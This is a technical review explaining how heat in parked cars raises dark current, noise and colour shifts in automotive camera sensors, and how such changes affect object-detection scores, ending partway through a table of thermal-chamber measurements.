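# High Operating Temperature and Automotive Cameras: Effects on Image Sensors and Object Detection

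## How a car camera turns light into detections, and how hot it gets

Automotive cameras are small digital cameras that supply images to a car's driver-assistance or self-driving software. An object detector in that software searches each image for vehicles, pedestrians and other objects, and its output can trigger a warning or braking. Cameras in a car parked in summer sun can reach temperatures far above those at which engineers usually record images to train and test detectors. Heat adds unwanted charge to the pixels, slightly alters their response to colour, and can move the lens out of focus. Engineers know much more about these changes to the image than about how they affect a detector.

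### From light to an image

Suppose a pedestrian steps onto the road at dusk. Light from the headlamps scatters off the pedestrian's coat, and the camera's lens focuses some of it onto the image sensor, a silicon chip with a grid of millions of light-sensitive cells. Each cell supplies one pixel and contains a photodiode. When a photon with enough energy enters the photodiode, the silicon absorbs it and frees an electron. The resulting current, according to Li, Moreau and Ibanez-Guzman (2022), in *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles*, is roughly proportional to the intensity of the light. Some photons free no electron. The share that does is the quantum efficiency, which depends on the wavelength λ:

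η(λ) = electrons out / photons in

A pixel with a quantum efficiency of 60% for green light collects about 600 electrons from 1,000 green photons. Heat also frees electrons in the silicon, even without light. These electrons make up the dark current, and in the pixel's output they are indistinguishable from electrons freed by light.

A photodiode measures only the amount of light, so manufacturers put a mosaic of colour filters over the grid. The most common is the Bayer pattern, a repeating square of one red, two green and one blue filter. Some car cameras use RCCC or RCCB patterns, where C stands for a clear filter that lets all colours through and gathers more light at night. In the data sheet for a driver-assistance sensor, ON Semiconductor's *AR0220 1/1.8-Inch CMOS Digital Image Sensor* (2017), a clear pixel yields 135,000 electrons per lux-second and a green one 60,500, so the same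 dark current degrades the signal more under a green filter. Silicon also responds to near-infrared light, which the eye cannot see, up to about 1,100 nanometres. Another filter in front of the sensor blocks this light to keep the colours accurate. Each sensor model has its own colour sensitivities (*Mobile Computational Photography*, 2021), so the camera has to convert its raw red, green and blue values into a standard colour space. Engineers who tune this conversion at one temperature are assuming that the sensitivities are the same at others.

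The AR0220 resets its rows of pixels one after another and later reads them in the same order. The time between reset and reading is the exposure, which can last no longer than about 17 milliseconds at 60 frames per second. The chip then amplifies each pixel's signal by up to four times, converts it into a 12-bit number, and can multiply that number by up to eight. In dim light, the camera needs a long exposure and high gain, so thermal electrons have the most time to build up, and the chip amplifies them as much as the signal from the pedestrian. A metal shield keeps light from pixels along two edges of the grid. The chip uses their values to track the black level, the raw value that represents no light.

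The raw mosaic goes to the image signal processor (ISP), which fills in the two missing colours at every pixel from neighbouring pixels, reduces noise, sharpens edges, corrects lens distortion, resizes the picture and compresses it (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020, *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*). If heat causes a wrong raw value at one pixel, the filling-in step carries the error into the colours of the pixels around it, so a single bright point can leave the ISP as a small coloured blot.

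### From an image to hits and misses

The detector is usually a neural network. For each image it returns a list of rectangles, or boxes, each with a class such as "car" and a confidence score. To find out whether a box is right, testers compare it with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, give the usual rule, which rests on the ratio called intersection over union (IoU):

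IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one of them covers

A box whose IoU with a real object exceeds a set limit, typically 0.5, is a true positive. Any other box is a false positive, and a real object without a matching box is a false negative. If the detector draws a box of the right size, 100 pixels by 100, but 20 pixels too far to the left, the overlap is 8,000 pixels and the union 12,000, for an IoU of 0.67. That is enough at a limit of 0.5, but KITTI, a widely used set of street images from Karlsruhe, requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars. There the box counts as a false positive and the car as a false negative. An image flaw that slightly shifts or resizes the boxes, as blur might, can therefore lower a score even when the detector has found every car.

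The second choice is the confidence threshold, the minimum score a box needs to count as a detection. In a test with five cars, for example, a detector might return six boxes with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. The boxes at 0.80 and 0.50 match no car. The other four each match a different car, and the fifth car has no box.

| Threshold | True positives | False positives | Missed cars | Recall | Precision |
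|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Recall is the share of the five cars that the detector finds, and precision the share of its accepted boxes that are right. Raising the threshold removes false alarms and adds misses, the trade that *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) also describes. Average precision (AP) condenses the whole trade into one number. In KITTI's version, testers take the best precision available at each of 40 evenly spaced levels of recall, or beyond that level, and average the results. Here the precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.40, then 0.75 up to 0.60, then 0.67 up to 0.80, and zero after that because no threshold recovers the fifth car:

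AP = 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0 ≈ 0.68

The mean of this figure over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP), which most published comparisons of detectors report.

AP depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same even when a worse image makes the detector miss more objects. Suppose that noise lowered all six scores by 0.25. Their order would not change, so AP would still be 0.68. But a car runs its detector at one fixed threshold. At a threshold of 0.60, only two boxes would remain instead of four, and recall would fall from 0.60 to 0.40.

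### Where the heat comes from

A forward-looking camera usually sits between the rear-view mirror and the windscreen, in direct sun. Sridharan, Gupta and Sailor (2022) put the sun load there at around 1,000 watts per square metre in *Thermal Management of a Windshield Mounted Intelligent Forward View Camera*. They add that the decorative cover around the module traps warm air.

*Assessment of ultraviolet and infrared radiation transmission through automobile windshields* reports infrared readings from 20 car models on sunny days in June 2021. The mean was 124.6 milliwatts per square centimetre outside and 60.4 behind the windscreen, so about half of the infrared passed through the glass. The absolute values look too high, because the outside mean equals 1,246 watts per square metre, which is more than the figure Sridharan and colleagues use for the whole solar spectrum. The ratio is therefore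 more trustworthy than the levels. Readings behind the windscreen ranged from 26 to 98 milliwatts per square centimetre, which suggests that the choice of glass makes a large difference to a camera's surroundings.

An experiment on two Cadillacs in Colorado supports that. Rugh, Chaney and colleagues (2006), in *Reduction in Vehicle Temperatures and Fuel Use from Cabin Ventilation, Solar-Reflective Paint*, parked the cars side by side in the summer sun, one unmodified and the other with heat-reflecting glass, reflective paint and a solar-powered fan. With the outside air at 27.7 °C, the inner surface of the unmodified car's windscreen reached 68.7 °C, its dashboard 77.0 °C, and the air at the height of a passenger's mouth 57.0 °C. The modified car's windscreen stayed at 48.3 °C. Nearly all of that 20 °C difference came from the windscreen glass, because the difference hardly shrank when the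 team removed the fan and put ordinary glass in the other windows.

This was a mild day. Researchers at the Florida Solar Energy Center recorded air temperatures of 150 °F (66 °C) and dashboard temperatures of nearly 200 °F (93 °C) in unshaded cars. Cars also get hot in cooler countries. *Materials Selection, Environmental Ageing, and Circular Design of Canine Vehicle Restraint Systems*, a review of materials for dog harnesses, cites two years of monitoring in four British cars, whose cabins reached 54.5 °C and passed 35 °C at times from April to September. The review also gives dashboard temperatures of 69 °C after about an hour in the sun and 48 °C in the shade. None of these figures is for a camera. The closest substitute is the temperature of the windscreen's inner surface, because the camera is mounted just behind it.

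Cars stand parked for about 10 to 20 times as long as they drive, and more than a third of them are parked in the open, according to earlier work cited in *Environmental conditions driven method for automobile cabin pre-conditioning with multi-satisfaction objectives* (Li, Chen and Lan, 2022). What a parked camera records seldom matters, so heat is likely to cause the most trouble in the first minutes of a drive, when the cabin is still hot and the electronics have begun to add their own heat. Air conditioning and airflow over the moving car then carry heat away, though there is less airflow in slow traffic.

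Texas Instruments, which sells temperature sensors for camera modules and so has an interest in the problem, names three sources of heat inside them: the power-supply chip, the processor that analyses the images, and a small heater that clears condensation from the glass. In a later note (2022), the company says the processor is usually the main source in cameras that have one, and that the modules' small size makes self-heating worse. Surround-view cameras on the outside of the car send their images to a central computer, so they avoid the processor's heat, but they can still warm up quickly. Heat from defrosting may also affect the picture before it reaches the lens. *Optical Performance of ADAS Camera under Thermal-Induced Structural Deformation of Windshield* (2026) simulates how a warm windscreen bends in front of the camera.

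### Air, housing and junction temperature

"The camera was at 70 °C" may refer to the air outside the car, the air in the cabin, the air under the camera's cover, or the housing. *Whether Hot or Cold*, by the camera maker Basler, explains that the operating temperature in a camera manual is normally the highest temperature the housing may reach at a defined point. No fixed rule converts this into the temperature of the surrounding air or of the camera's interior, so the relationship has to be measured on the particular camera. Dark current depends on another temperature, that of the silicon, which is called the junction temperature.

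The silicon is warmer than the air around it because the chip turns electrical power into heat, and this heat has to flow out through the package and the circuit board. To a first approximation,

junction temperature = air temperature + power × thermal resistance

where the thermal resistance is the number of degrees of warming per watt. ON Semiconductor rates the AR0220 for −40 to +105 °C in the surrounding air and −40 to +125 °C at the junction, and gives its typical consumption as 0.424 watts when it combines three exposures per frame. At that power a thermal resistance of 47 °C per watt would use up the whole 20 °C between the two upper limits. "Air" here has to mean the air next to the chip, which the processor and the sun have already warmed. The range is common in the industry: STMicroelectronics' *VD8640*, another automotive sensor, has the same junction limits.

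A rating of this kind covers only whether the chip works, not the quality of its images. Texas Instruments states that image quality begins to fall before the sensor reaches 125 °C, because current and noise inside it grow with temperature. The Colorado windscreen, at 69 °C, was 36 °C below the AR0220's limit for air temperature. If the glass were hotter than the outside air by the same amount on a 45 °C day, it would reach about 86 °C, a rough extrapolation that is still within the limit. A camera can therefore stay within its specifications while getting much hotter than it was when engineers collected its training images.

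### In what sense heat is a corner case

Engineers call a rare or unusual condition that may defeat a perception system a corner case. The best-known classification for cameras comes from a group at Braunschweig and Volkswagen. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, sort corner cases into five levels by how hard they are to detect in theory, from easiest to hardest:

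- **Pixel level:** wrong values in a few pixels (dead pixels, a leaf on the windscreen) or in many (overexposure at the end of a tunnel).
- **Domain level:** a shift in the look of the whole image, for example through snow, darkness or an unfamiliar country.
- **Object level:** something new, such as a bear in a residential street.
- **Scene level:** familiar things in odd places or numbers, such as a fallen tree or a demonstration.
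- **Scenario level:** a pattern that shows only over several images, such as a person stepping out from behind a trailer.

The effects of heat fit the bottom two levels, pixel and domain. Hot pixels, which appear bright in the dark because their dark current is unusually high, are local pixel-level errors, like dead pixels. A general rise in noise, a colour shift or a loss of focus fits the domain level because it changes the entire image while the street stays the same. The match is not exact, since heavy noise could also count as a pixel-level error that affects many pixels. Heat effects fit even less well with the general definition that Breitenstein and colleagues adopt from earlier work, under which a corner case requires "a non-predictable relevant object/class in a relevant location". A hot sensor's image of an ordinary pedestrian contains no such object.

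Published lists of camera faults mostly omit heat. Heidecker and colleagues extended the corner-case scheme to radar and laser scanners in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021). Their table, as reproduced in *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022), gives low temperature as an example of a radar fault. For cameras, it lists dead pixels, a broken lens, dirt and overexposure, but not temperature. Ceccarelli and Secci include heat among their camera failures, but they describe a different mechanism, in which lubricant evaporates from the moving parts of the lens. They left heat out of their experiments on six detectors because its effect on the image was "not univocally determined".

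In 2025 Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, objected to the whole practice of defining corner cases by example. Breitenstein and colleagues' examples include a traffic jam, they noted, while the self-driving systems then on sale from BMW and Daimler worked only in traffic jams. Their alternative refers to the training data. If x is an image, y its label and P the distribution of the images and labels in the training set, then x is a corner case when

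P(x, y) ≈ 0

that is, when the training set holds practically nothing like it. Where the objects are familiar and only the appearance is new, they speak of a "co-variate" corner case, and this category takes in both the pixel and the domain level. For heat the definition is an improvement. It no longer matters whether noise counts as many bad pixels or as one shifted image. It also follows that no particular temperature makes a corner case: an image from a sensor at 90 °C is one for a detector that has only ever trained on cool images, and stops being one once the training set includes enough hot images, or good imitations of them.

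The definition is hard to apply because P can't be measured directly. Schmidt and colleagues estimate it from the internal activations of a neural network, so the estimate depends partly on the network. Rarity doesn't by itself imply harm, though they found some evidence linking the two in tests with artificial fog. Light fog was hard to distinguish from the training images and only slightly reduced the accuracy of their segmentation networks, which label every pixel. Thick fog was easy to recognise and reduced accuracy more. They also imitated sensor failure with random noise and white boxes, and their method recognised both more reliably as they grew more severe. The smallest white box covered 0.7% of the image because the method couldn't reliably detect smaller ones. On a sensor with the AR0220's resolution, that would be about 12,000 adjoining pixels, whereas heat produces scattered single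 points.

The older levels are still in use. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a test set for driving software, describes corner cases as a range from sensor and appearance shifts to dangerous interactions in traffic. The levels help describe what kind of change heat makes to an image. Judging whether a given detector is likely to have trouble with that change requires knowing the temperatures at which its training images were taken and how much the image changes with each additional degree.

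## What physics predicts for a hot image sensor

Over a small temperature range, each degree of warming multiplies a sensor's dark current by nearly the same factor, so a rise of 70 °C can increase it several hundred times. The same rise changes the sensor's response to light far less, and by different amounts for red, green and blue. Both effects depend on how electrons break free of their bonds in silicon.

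### Two ways heat frees an electron

An electron in a silicon crystal needs a minimum energy to leave its bond and move freely. This energy is the band gap, Eg, about 1.12 electronvolts near room temperature. Thermal vibration supplies energy on the scale of kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature in kelvin. At 35 °C, kT is 0.027 electronvolts, about a fortieth of the gap. Only a tiny share of electrons gain enough energy by chance, and that share grows exponentially as kT rises. In pure silicon, the number of free electrons per unit of volume is

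nᵢ ∝ T^1.5 × exp(−Eg / 2kT)

where ∝ means "proportional to".

Widenhorn, Blouke and colleagues (2002), in *Temperature dependence of dark current in a CCD*, derive the two main kinds of dark current from this number. CCDs are an older design than the CMOS sensors in today's cars, but both processes occur in CMOS sensors too.

One kind starts at defects. A stray metal atom can give an electron a foothold about halfway up the gap, so that the electron escapes in two smaller steps. If this happens in the depletion region, the part of the pixel with an electric field, the field sweeps the electron away before it can fall back. With x for the depth of that region, A for the pixel's area and τ for a lifetime that shortens as defects multiply, the pixel collects per second

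generation current = x A nᵢ / 2τ ∝ T^1.5 × exp(−Eg / 2kT)

Electrons also break free in the silicon outside the field. Some of them wander to the edge of the depletion region, where the field collects them. Their concentration is proportional to nᵢ², which gives

diffusion current ∝ nᵢ² ∝ T^3 × exp(−Eg / kT)

Warming that multiplies the generation current by 10 multiplies the diffusion current by 100. A third source of dark current is the surface, where the silicon meets its oxide layer. Widenhorn and colleagues ran their chip in a mode that almost completely suppresses this surface current.

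Physicists plot the logarithm of the dark current against 1/kT to tell which process dominates. The slope gives the activation energy, the height of the barrier electrons must cross. According to *PySiPMGUI* (2026), a paper on software for testing light detectors, a value near the band gap, Eg, points to diffusion, and one near Eg/2 points to defects. Widenhorn and colleagues measured 222,784 pixels between −51 and +18 °C. The activation energy of the average dark current rose from 0.57 electronvolts at the cold end to 1.14 at the warm end, almost exactly half the gap and the full gap, respectively. In their fit, the two currents are equal at about −3 °C, and by 18 °C the diffusion current is about seven times the defect current. Almost all the dark current in a similar chip behind a hot windscreen would come from diffusion.

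Newer sensors show a similar pattern. *A megapixel time-gated SPAD image sensor for 2D and 3D imaging applications* (2019) describes a chip that counts single photons. Above 30 °C, about 80% of its pixels had an activation energy of 1.1 electronvolts. The other 20%, which had the highest dark counts, had activation energies between 0.55 and 1.1 electronvolts, so defects contributed to their dark counts.

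As manufacturing has become cleaner, CMOS sensors have come to produce less dark current, but what remains grows faster with heat. *Dark Current Limiting Mechanisms in CMOS Image Sensors* (McGrath, Tobin and colleagues, 2017) reports that dark current per unit area has fallen 4,000-fold since the 1970s, as manufacturers removed metal contamination and treated the surfaces. Over the same period, the warming needed to double it at 60 °C fell from about 11 to 6 °C. McGrath and colleagues add that nobody has established where the remaining current comes from. This matters little for predicting dark current in a hot camera, because current from defects near the edge of the band gap, or from electrons that drift in from surfaces outside the electric field, would rise with temperature about as steeply as ordinary diffusion current.

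### Why dark current doubles every 5 to 10 °C

Both formulas have the form T^n × exp(−E/kT). Differentiating the logarithm shows the fraction by which the current grows per degree:

growth per degree = n/T + E/kT²

The doubling interval is approximately the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) divided by this growth rate. For generation current at 35 °C (308 K), n is 1.5 and E is half the band gap, so the two terms are 0.005 and 0.069 per degree. The current therefore grows by about 7.3% per degree and doubles every 9.4 °C. For diffusion current, n and E are both twice as large, so the doubling interval is half as long.

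| Temperature of the silicon | Doubling interval, generation | Doubling interval, diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 8.6 °C | 4.3 °C |
| 35 °C | 9.4 °C | 4.7 °C |
| 60 °C | 11.0 °C | 5.5 °C |
| 105 °C | 14.0 °C | 7.0 °C |

The values at 60 °C are close to the 11 and 6 °C that McGrath and colleagues report, which is good evidence for the formulas. The table also accounts for the usual rule of thumb that the doubling interval is about 5 to 10 °C, given in *In-Pixel Temperature Sensors with an Accuracy of ±0.25 °C* (Abarca and Theuwissen, 2020). The two columns span roughly this range at ordinary temperatures, and a sensor with both currents has an interval between the two. One example is the 8.3 °C measured in *Multispectral CCD-in-CMOS Time Delay Integration imager for high resolution Earth observation* (2021).

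Within each column, the doubling interval lengthens with temperature because the barrier term is divided by T². The barrier stays nearly the same while kT grows, so each further degree makes less difference. In a real sensor, the interval can shorten for a while before it lengthens, because diffusion takes over from generation as the sensor warms, moving it from the slower column to the faster one.

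The table treats the band gap as constant, although it narrows slightly as silicon warms. Accounting for this narrowing with the formula that Widenhorn and colleagues use shortens the intervals at 35 and 105 °C by 6 to 7%.

The choice between the two formulas matters in practice because engineers also use them to simulate noise. Konnik and Welsh (2014), in *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors*, describe both terms but build their simulator on the generation formula alone. They also quote a doubling interval of 6 to 8 °C, but the interval given by that formula is longer at any temperature above about 20 °C. Zeng (2025), in *PGRF*, uses the same formula to make noisy images for training a neural network that brightens dark pictures. If the user measures the dark current in a cool laboratory and uses the formula to extrapolate to a hot car, the simulated sensor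 will probably have far too little noise. Measuring the dark current at the temperature of interest avoids this problem.

### A worked example from 35 to 105 °C

Lizzana, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of the GIGAPYX-4600 CMOS visible image sensor*, tested a 46-megapixel chip intended for space telescopes. It isn't an automotive part and serves here only to illustrate the extrapolation. In a room at about 20 °C, the chip settled at 35 °C, where its median dark current was 35 electrons per second per pixel. The manufacturer, Pyxalis, says the dark current doubles with every 7.2 °C of warming.

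Pyxalis itself had measured only 24 electrons per second at 35 °C. If dark current doubles every 7.2 °C, a temperature difference of 4 °C between the two tests would explain the discrepancy. That is quite possible, since Lizzana and colleagues placed their thermometer on the ceramic package beside the pixels, not on the silicon, and junction temperature is hard to determine precisely even in a laboratory.

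In an exposure of 33 milliseconds, one frame at 30 frames per second, 35 electrons per second add up to about 1.2 electrons. Warming the silicon from 35 to 105 °C multiplies this by a factor that depends heavily on the formula:

- **Generation alone:** (378/308)^1.5 = 1.36 from the power of T, times 50 from the exponential, for a rise of about 68-fold.
- **A fixed 7.2 °C interval:** 2^(70/7.2), or about 840-fold.
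- **Diffusion alone:** the square of 68, or about 4,600-fold.

Suppose that the light in the same exposure frees 100 electrons, as it might from a dark coat at night. Photons arrive at random, so this count has a shot noise of √100 = 10 electrons. The dark electrons appear at random too. Independent random variations add as squares, which gives

SNR = S / √(S + D)

where S is the number of electrons from light and D the number from heat.

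| Assumption | Dark electrons per exposure | Noise (electrons) | SNR | SNR in decibels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 °C | 1.2 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 20 |
| 105 °C, generation alone | 79 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 17 |
| 105 °C, fixed 7.2 °C interval | 975 | 32.8 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 105 °C, diffusion alone | 5,300 | 74 | 1.4 | 3 |

The fixed doubling interval gives a reasonable middle estimate, but the actual rise could be larger. If the interval were exactly 7.2 °C at 35 °C and resulted from a mixture of the two currents, diffusion would supply about 31% of the dark current at that temperature. By 105 °C it would supply 97%, and the total dark current would have risen about 1,500-fold. Including the narrowing of the band gap also raises the estimates for the pure cases, to about 91-fold for generation and 8,300-fold for diffusion. A large rise can therefore be predicted with confidence, but only a measurement at high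 temperature can show whether a particular sensor's dark current increases 100-fold or several thousand-fold.

The example leaves out read noise, the random error that the electronics add when they read a pixel. In the low-gain mode that Lizzana and colleagues tested, read noise was 12 electrons, enough to lower the SNR at 35 °C from 9.9 to 6.4. At 105 °C with the fixed interval, it would lower the SNR only from 3.0 to 2.9, because the dark current's shot noise is much larger. The chip's high-gain mode has a read noise of 1.5 electrons, which hardly lowers the SNR at either temperature. A sensor with low read noise therefore loses a larger share of its SNR to heat than one with high read noise, though it still gives the better image. In high-gain mode each pixel can hold only 5,000 electrons, so the dark charge predicted by the diffusion estimate would fill it even with no light.

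Heat adds much less noise, relative to the signal, in bright parts of a scene. With 10,000 electrons from light, 975 dark electrons lower the SNR only from 100 to 95. A short exposure also helps, because the hot pixel collects only about 30 dark electrons in one millisecond. By this calculation, noise from heat should matter most when a car starts driving in the dark with its camera still hot from the day.

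A sensor's dark current at room temperature matters as much as how fast it rises with heat. The imager with the 8.3 °C doubling interval had a dark current of 10,200 electrons per second at room temperature, so it would collect about 340 dark electrons in 33 milliseconds without any heating. Its pixels are only slightly larger than those of the GIGAPYX.

### What subtraction can remove

The 975 dark electrons harm the image in three ways, and subtraction affects each differently. The first is the mean offset, which adds an average of 975 electrons to each pixel and makes black look grey. If a camera can estimate this mean, for example from its shielded pixels, it can subtract it to restore the black level.

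Shot noise remains after that subtraction. A pixel may collect 940 dark electrons in one frame and 1,010 in the next, and the camera cannot distinguish electrons released by heat from those released by light. The standard deviation is √975, or about 31 electrons. The SNR of 3.0 in the example already assumes perfect subtraction of the offset. *High-Precision Photometry with a scientific CMOS Camera* (2025) reports the same effect on a small scale in a cooled astronomical camera. When the camera subtracted its stored dark image, the mean dark level fell from 1.62 to 0.61 electrons per second and a bright glow near the edges mostly disappeared, but the glow's shot noise remained, and some pixels ended up with negative values.

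The third kind of harm is dark signal non-uniformity (DSNU), the fixed differences between pixels. It grows in proportion to the dark charge, whereas shot noise grows only with the square root. Konnik and Welsh give its typical size as 0.1 to 0.4 times the mean dark signal:

DSNU = (0.1 to 0.4) × D

Dark signal varies from pixel to pixel by less than half an electron at 35 °C. When the mean dark signal is 975 electrons, the variation is 98 to 390 electrons, several times the shot noise. If the camera subtracted only the mean, even a variation of 98 electrons would lower the SNR from 3.0 to about 1.

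Measurements by Widenhorn and colleagues suggest that the lower end of the range is the better guess for a hot chip. As their chip warmed, the dark current became more even relative to its mean, and at 40 °C all pixels had fairly similar values. This is expected because defects vary from pixel to pixel, while diffusion depends on properties that all pixels share. Uneven heating, however, makes the dark current less even. Lizzana and colleagues saw a broad pattern across their dark images and attributed it to warmth from electronics at the sides of the chip. If dark current doubles every 7.2 °C, a one-degree difference between two regions changes it by 10%, which at 975 electrons is about as much as the signal from the coat.

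Hot pixels become less conspicuous for the same reason, but more harmful. If defects give one pixel an extra 350 electrons per second at 35 °C, it collects about 13 dark electrons in a 33-millisecond exposure, while its neighbours collect 1.2. If this extra current rises 68-fold by 105 °C, as expected for generation current, and the rest of the dark current rises 840-fold, the pixel collects about 1,760 dark electrons and its neighbours 975. The hot pixel's dark signal has fallen from 11 times its neighbours' to less than twice, but the excess has grown from 12 electrons to nearly 800.

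Because DSNU repeats from frame to frame, a camera can in principle subtract it using a dark frame, an image taken with no light on the sensor. For *Modelling dark current and hot pixels in imaging sensors*, Forcina and Carbone (2018) recorded dark frames with an astronomical CCD at −10, 0 and 10 °C, with exposures of up to ten minutes. They needed three classes of pixels to describe the chip, with about 1.2% of the pixels moderately hot and 0.2% very hot. Heat and longer exposure amplified the differences between pixels, but within each class, a pixel that deviated from the average twice as far as another continued to do so. No simple function of temperature and exposure fitted the average growth of all three classes. A stored pattern can therefore be scaled to a new temperature, but ordinary and hot pixels may need to be scaled differently.

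Subtracting a dark frame also adds random noise, as Widenhorn and colleagues point out, because the frame has shot noise of its own. In the worked example, subtracting a single dark frame would remove the pattern but raise the random noise from 33 to 45 electrons, for an SNR of 2.2. Subtracting the average of 16 dark frames would add far less noise, and the SNR would be nearly 3 again.

Abarca and Theuwissen note that a camera needs a new dark frame when the chip's temperature changes. In the example, a one-degree difference between the chip's temperature and the dark frame's leaves about 0.1 electrons of dark signal uncorrected at 35 °C. At 105 °C it leaves about 90 electrons, nearly as many as the signal itself.

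### Why warm silicon absorbs more red light

Heat also changes how many photons the sensor absorbs. A red photon with a wavelength of 650 nanometres carries 1.9 electronvolts, easily enough to lift an electron across the gap. In silicon, though, the electron must also change momentum, and a photon carries almost none, so the crystal must supply it through a phonon, a unit of vibration. *Improved Photometric Redshifts via Enhanced Estimates of System Response* (2012) explains that this need for a phonon makes absorption strongly dependent on temperature. A warm crystal vibrates more, so it absorbs these photons more readily. The narrower gap also increases absorption slightly.

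Photons above 3.4 electronvolts, at wavelengths shorter than about 380 nanometres, can free an electron without a phonon. *Demonstrating a broadband Photon Detection Efficiency model on VUV sensitive Silicon Photomultipliers* (2025) therefore expects temperature to matter from the infrared down to that wavelength, which includes all visible light. Yet it also cites a measurement at 450 nanometres, in the blue, that found a negligible effect. The thickness of the silicon helps to explain this. A layer of thickness d absorbs the share

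1 − exp(−αd)

of the light that enters it, where the absorption coefficient α is much larger for blue light than for red. Where the layer already absorbs nearly all the light, a larger α can add almost nothing. The following figures are invented round numbers that assume the same 10% rise in α for each colour.

| Colour | αd when cool | Share absorbed, cool | Share absorbed, warm | Relative gain |
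|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 5 | 99.3% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| Green | 2 | 86.5% | 88.9% | 2.8% |
| Red | 1 | 63.2% | 66.7% | 5.5% |

Red values rise most, then green, then blue. A grey patch that the camera had balanced to 200 in all three channels would come out at about 211 in red, 206 in green and 201 in blue, giving it a slightly warm tint. The thinner the layer, the larger these differences would be.

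Data from astronomy support the direction of the effect. *Direct measurement of the Kepler Space Telescope CCD's intra-pixel response function* (2019) calculates how deep light travels into silicon at different temperatures. The largest shift was for red light of about 650 nanometres, which silicon at −45 °C absorbs at the same depth as silicon at −85 °C absorbs light with a wavelength 20 nanometres shorter. *Precise Throughput Determination of the PanSTARRS Telescope and the Gigapixel Imager* (2010) reports that temperature changes the sensitivity of a large telescope camera by less than 0.1% at wavelengths under 900 nanometres, rising to 1% per degree at 1,000 nanometres. The change is therefore small in visible light but can be large in the near-infrared. A car camera whose infrared filter lets some near-infrared light through would probably show a stronger tint when hot.

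Besides absorption, heat changes how the layers on the chip reflect light and how easily electrons move through the chip. According to the silicon photomultiplier paper, the overall response differs between devices. The predicted order of red, green and blue should therefore hold for a typical sensor, but the size of the tint has to be measured.

### How a grey offset turns into a colour

Dark current can tint an image even though it adds the same charge under every colour filter. The cause is white balance, the step in which the ISP multiplies the three colours by different gains so that grey objects look grey. Suppose that a grey patch has raw values of 100 in red, 200 in green and 125 in blue. Gains of 2, 1 and 1.6 turn these into 200, 200 and 200. If heat adds an offset of 20 to each raw value and the camera fails to subtract it, the result is

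- **Red:** (100 + 20) × 2 = 240
- **Green:** (200 + 20) × 1 = 220
- **Blue:** (125 + 20) × 1.6 = 232

The patch is now too bright and slightly purple, because the offset raises red and blue more than green. An offset b adds b times the gain to each colour, whatever the brightness of the patch. Here it adds 40 to red, 20 to green and 32 to blue. On a patch one tenth as bright, which should come out at 20, 20 and 20, the same offset gives 60, 40 and 52, so the tint is strongest in the shadows. If the camera instead subtracts 20 too much, the original grey patch becomes 160, 180 and 168, which is greenish.

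New white-balance gains cannot cancel this tint, because it comes from an offset added to each colour. Stronger absorption instead multiplies each colour by a constant, which shifts light and dark areas in the same proportion, so new gains can correct it. If the camera lowered its red and blue gains until the patch at 240, 220 and 232 looked grey again, an object that should be black would still come out at about 37, 20 and 30.

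Photographs taken in low light show such casts. In *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026) trace unnatural colours in dark areas mainly to errors in the black level, whose causes include sensor temperature and exposure time. Software that brightens very dark images may multiply the raw values by 100 or more, which turns a tiny offset into a visible colour. They trained one network to estimate the error over the whole image and a second to remove the remaining noise. On the darker images from a Nikon camera, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of closeness to a clean reference image, rose from 40.2 decibels with a single network doing both tasks to 42.8 with two. The experiment shows how much black-level errors matter, but it didn't vary the temperature, so it doesn't show how much of the error heat causes.

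Noise can also produce a tint when the black level is exactly right. After the software subtracts the black level, the values of a black area scatter around zero. If it sets the negative values to zero before averaging, the average is too high because only the positive half of the noise is left. Mohammadi and colleagues found this mistake in the reference images of SIDD, a widely used set of smartphone photographs, where unequal white-balance gains had turned the excess purple. Averaging before clipping largely removed the cast.

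Clipping Gaussian noise at zero raises its mean by 0.4 times the standard deviation. The 31 electrons of dark shot noise at 105 °C would therefore leave a false offset of about 12 electrons in black areas. An ISP that clips before it smooths the image would turn this offset into a purple cast, even if its estimate of the mean dark current were perfect.

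## Laboratory measurements of hot sensors and of what correction leaves behind

In laboratory tests, recent automotive sensors change little up to a junction temperature of about 80 °C. Above that, noise rises quickly, and between 100 and 125 °C the tested sensors had lost roughly 5 to 15 decibels of SNR in the tones that heat affects most. Colours barely shifted. Correction inside the camera can remove most of the added dark level and part of the fixed-pattern noise, but none of the random noise. Most of the measurements come from sensor makers, which have reason to publish their best designs, so older or cheaper cameras may do worse.

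### One sensor in a thermal chamber

*Automotive Image Sensor Evaluation Report* (2024), a sample report from DXOMARK, covers a single unnamed automotive sensor. DXOMARK is a French company that tests cameras but doesn't make sensors. The testers put the sensor in a thermal chamber and photographed a chart of grey patches at five temperatures and six light levels, taking 30 images at each combination.

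| Chamber | Junction | Signal at which SNR is 1 (electrons) | Dynamic range (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 °C | 23 °C | 2.3 | 110.0 |
| 20 °C | 40 °C | 2.3 | 109.6 |
| 40 °C | 66 °C | 2.6 | 109.8 |
| 60 °C | 87 °C | 3.8 | 105.8 |
| 80 °C | 115 °C | 11.6 | 96.2 |

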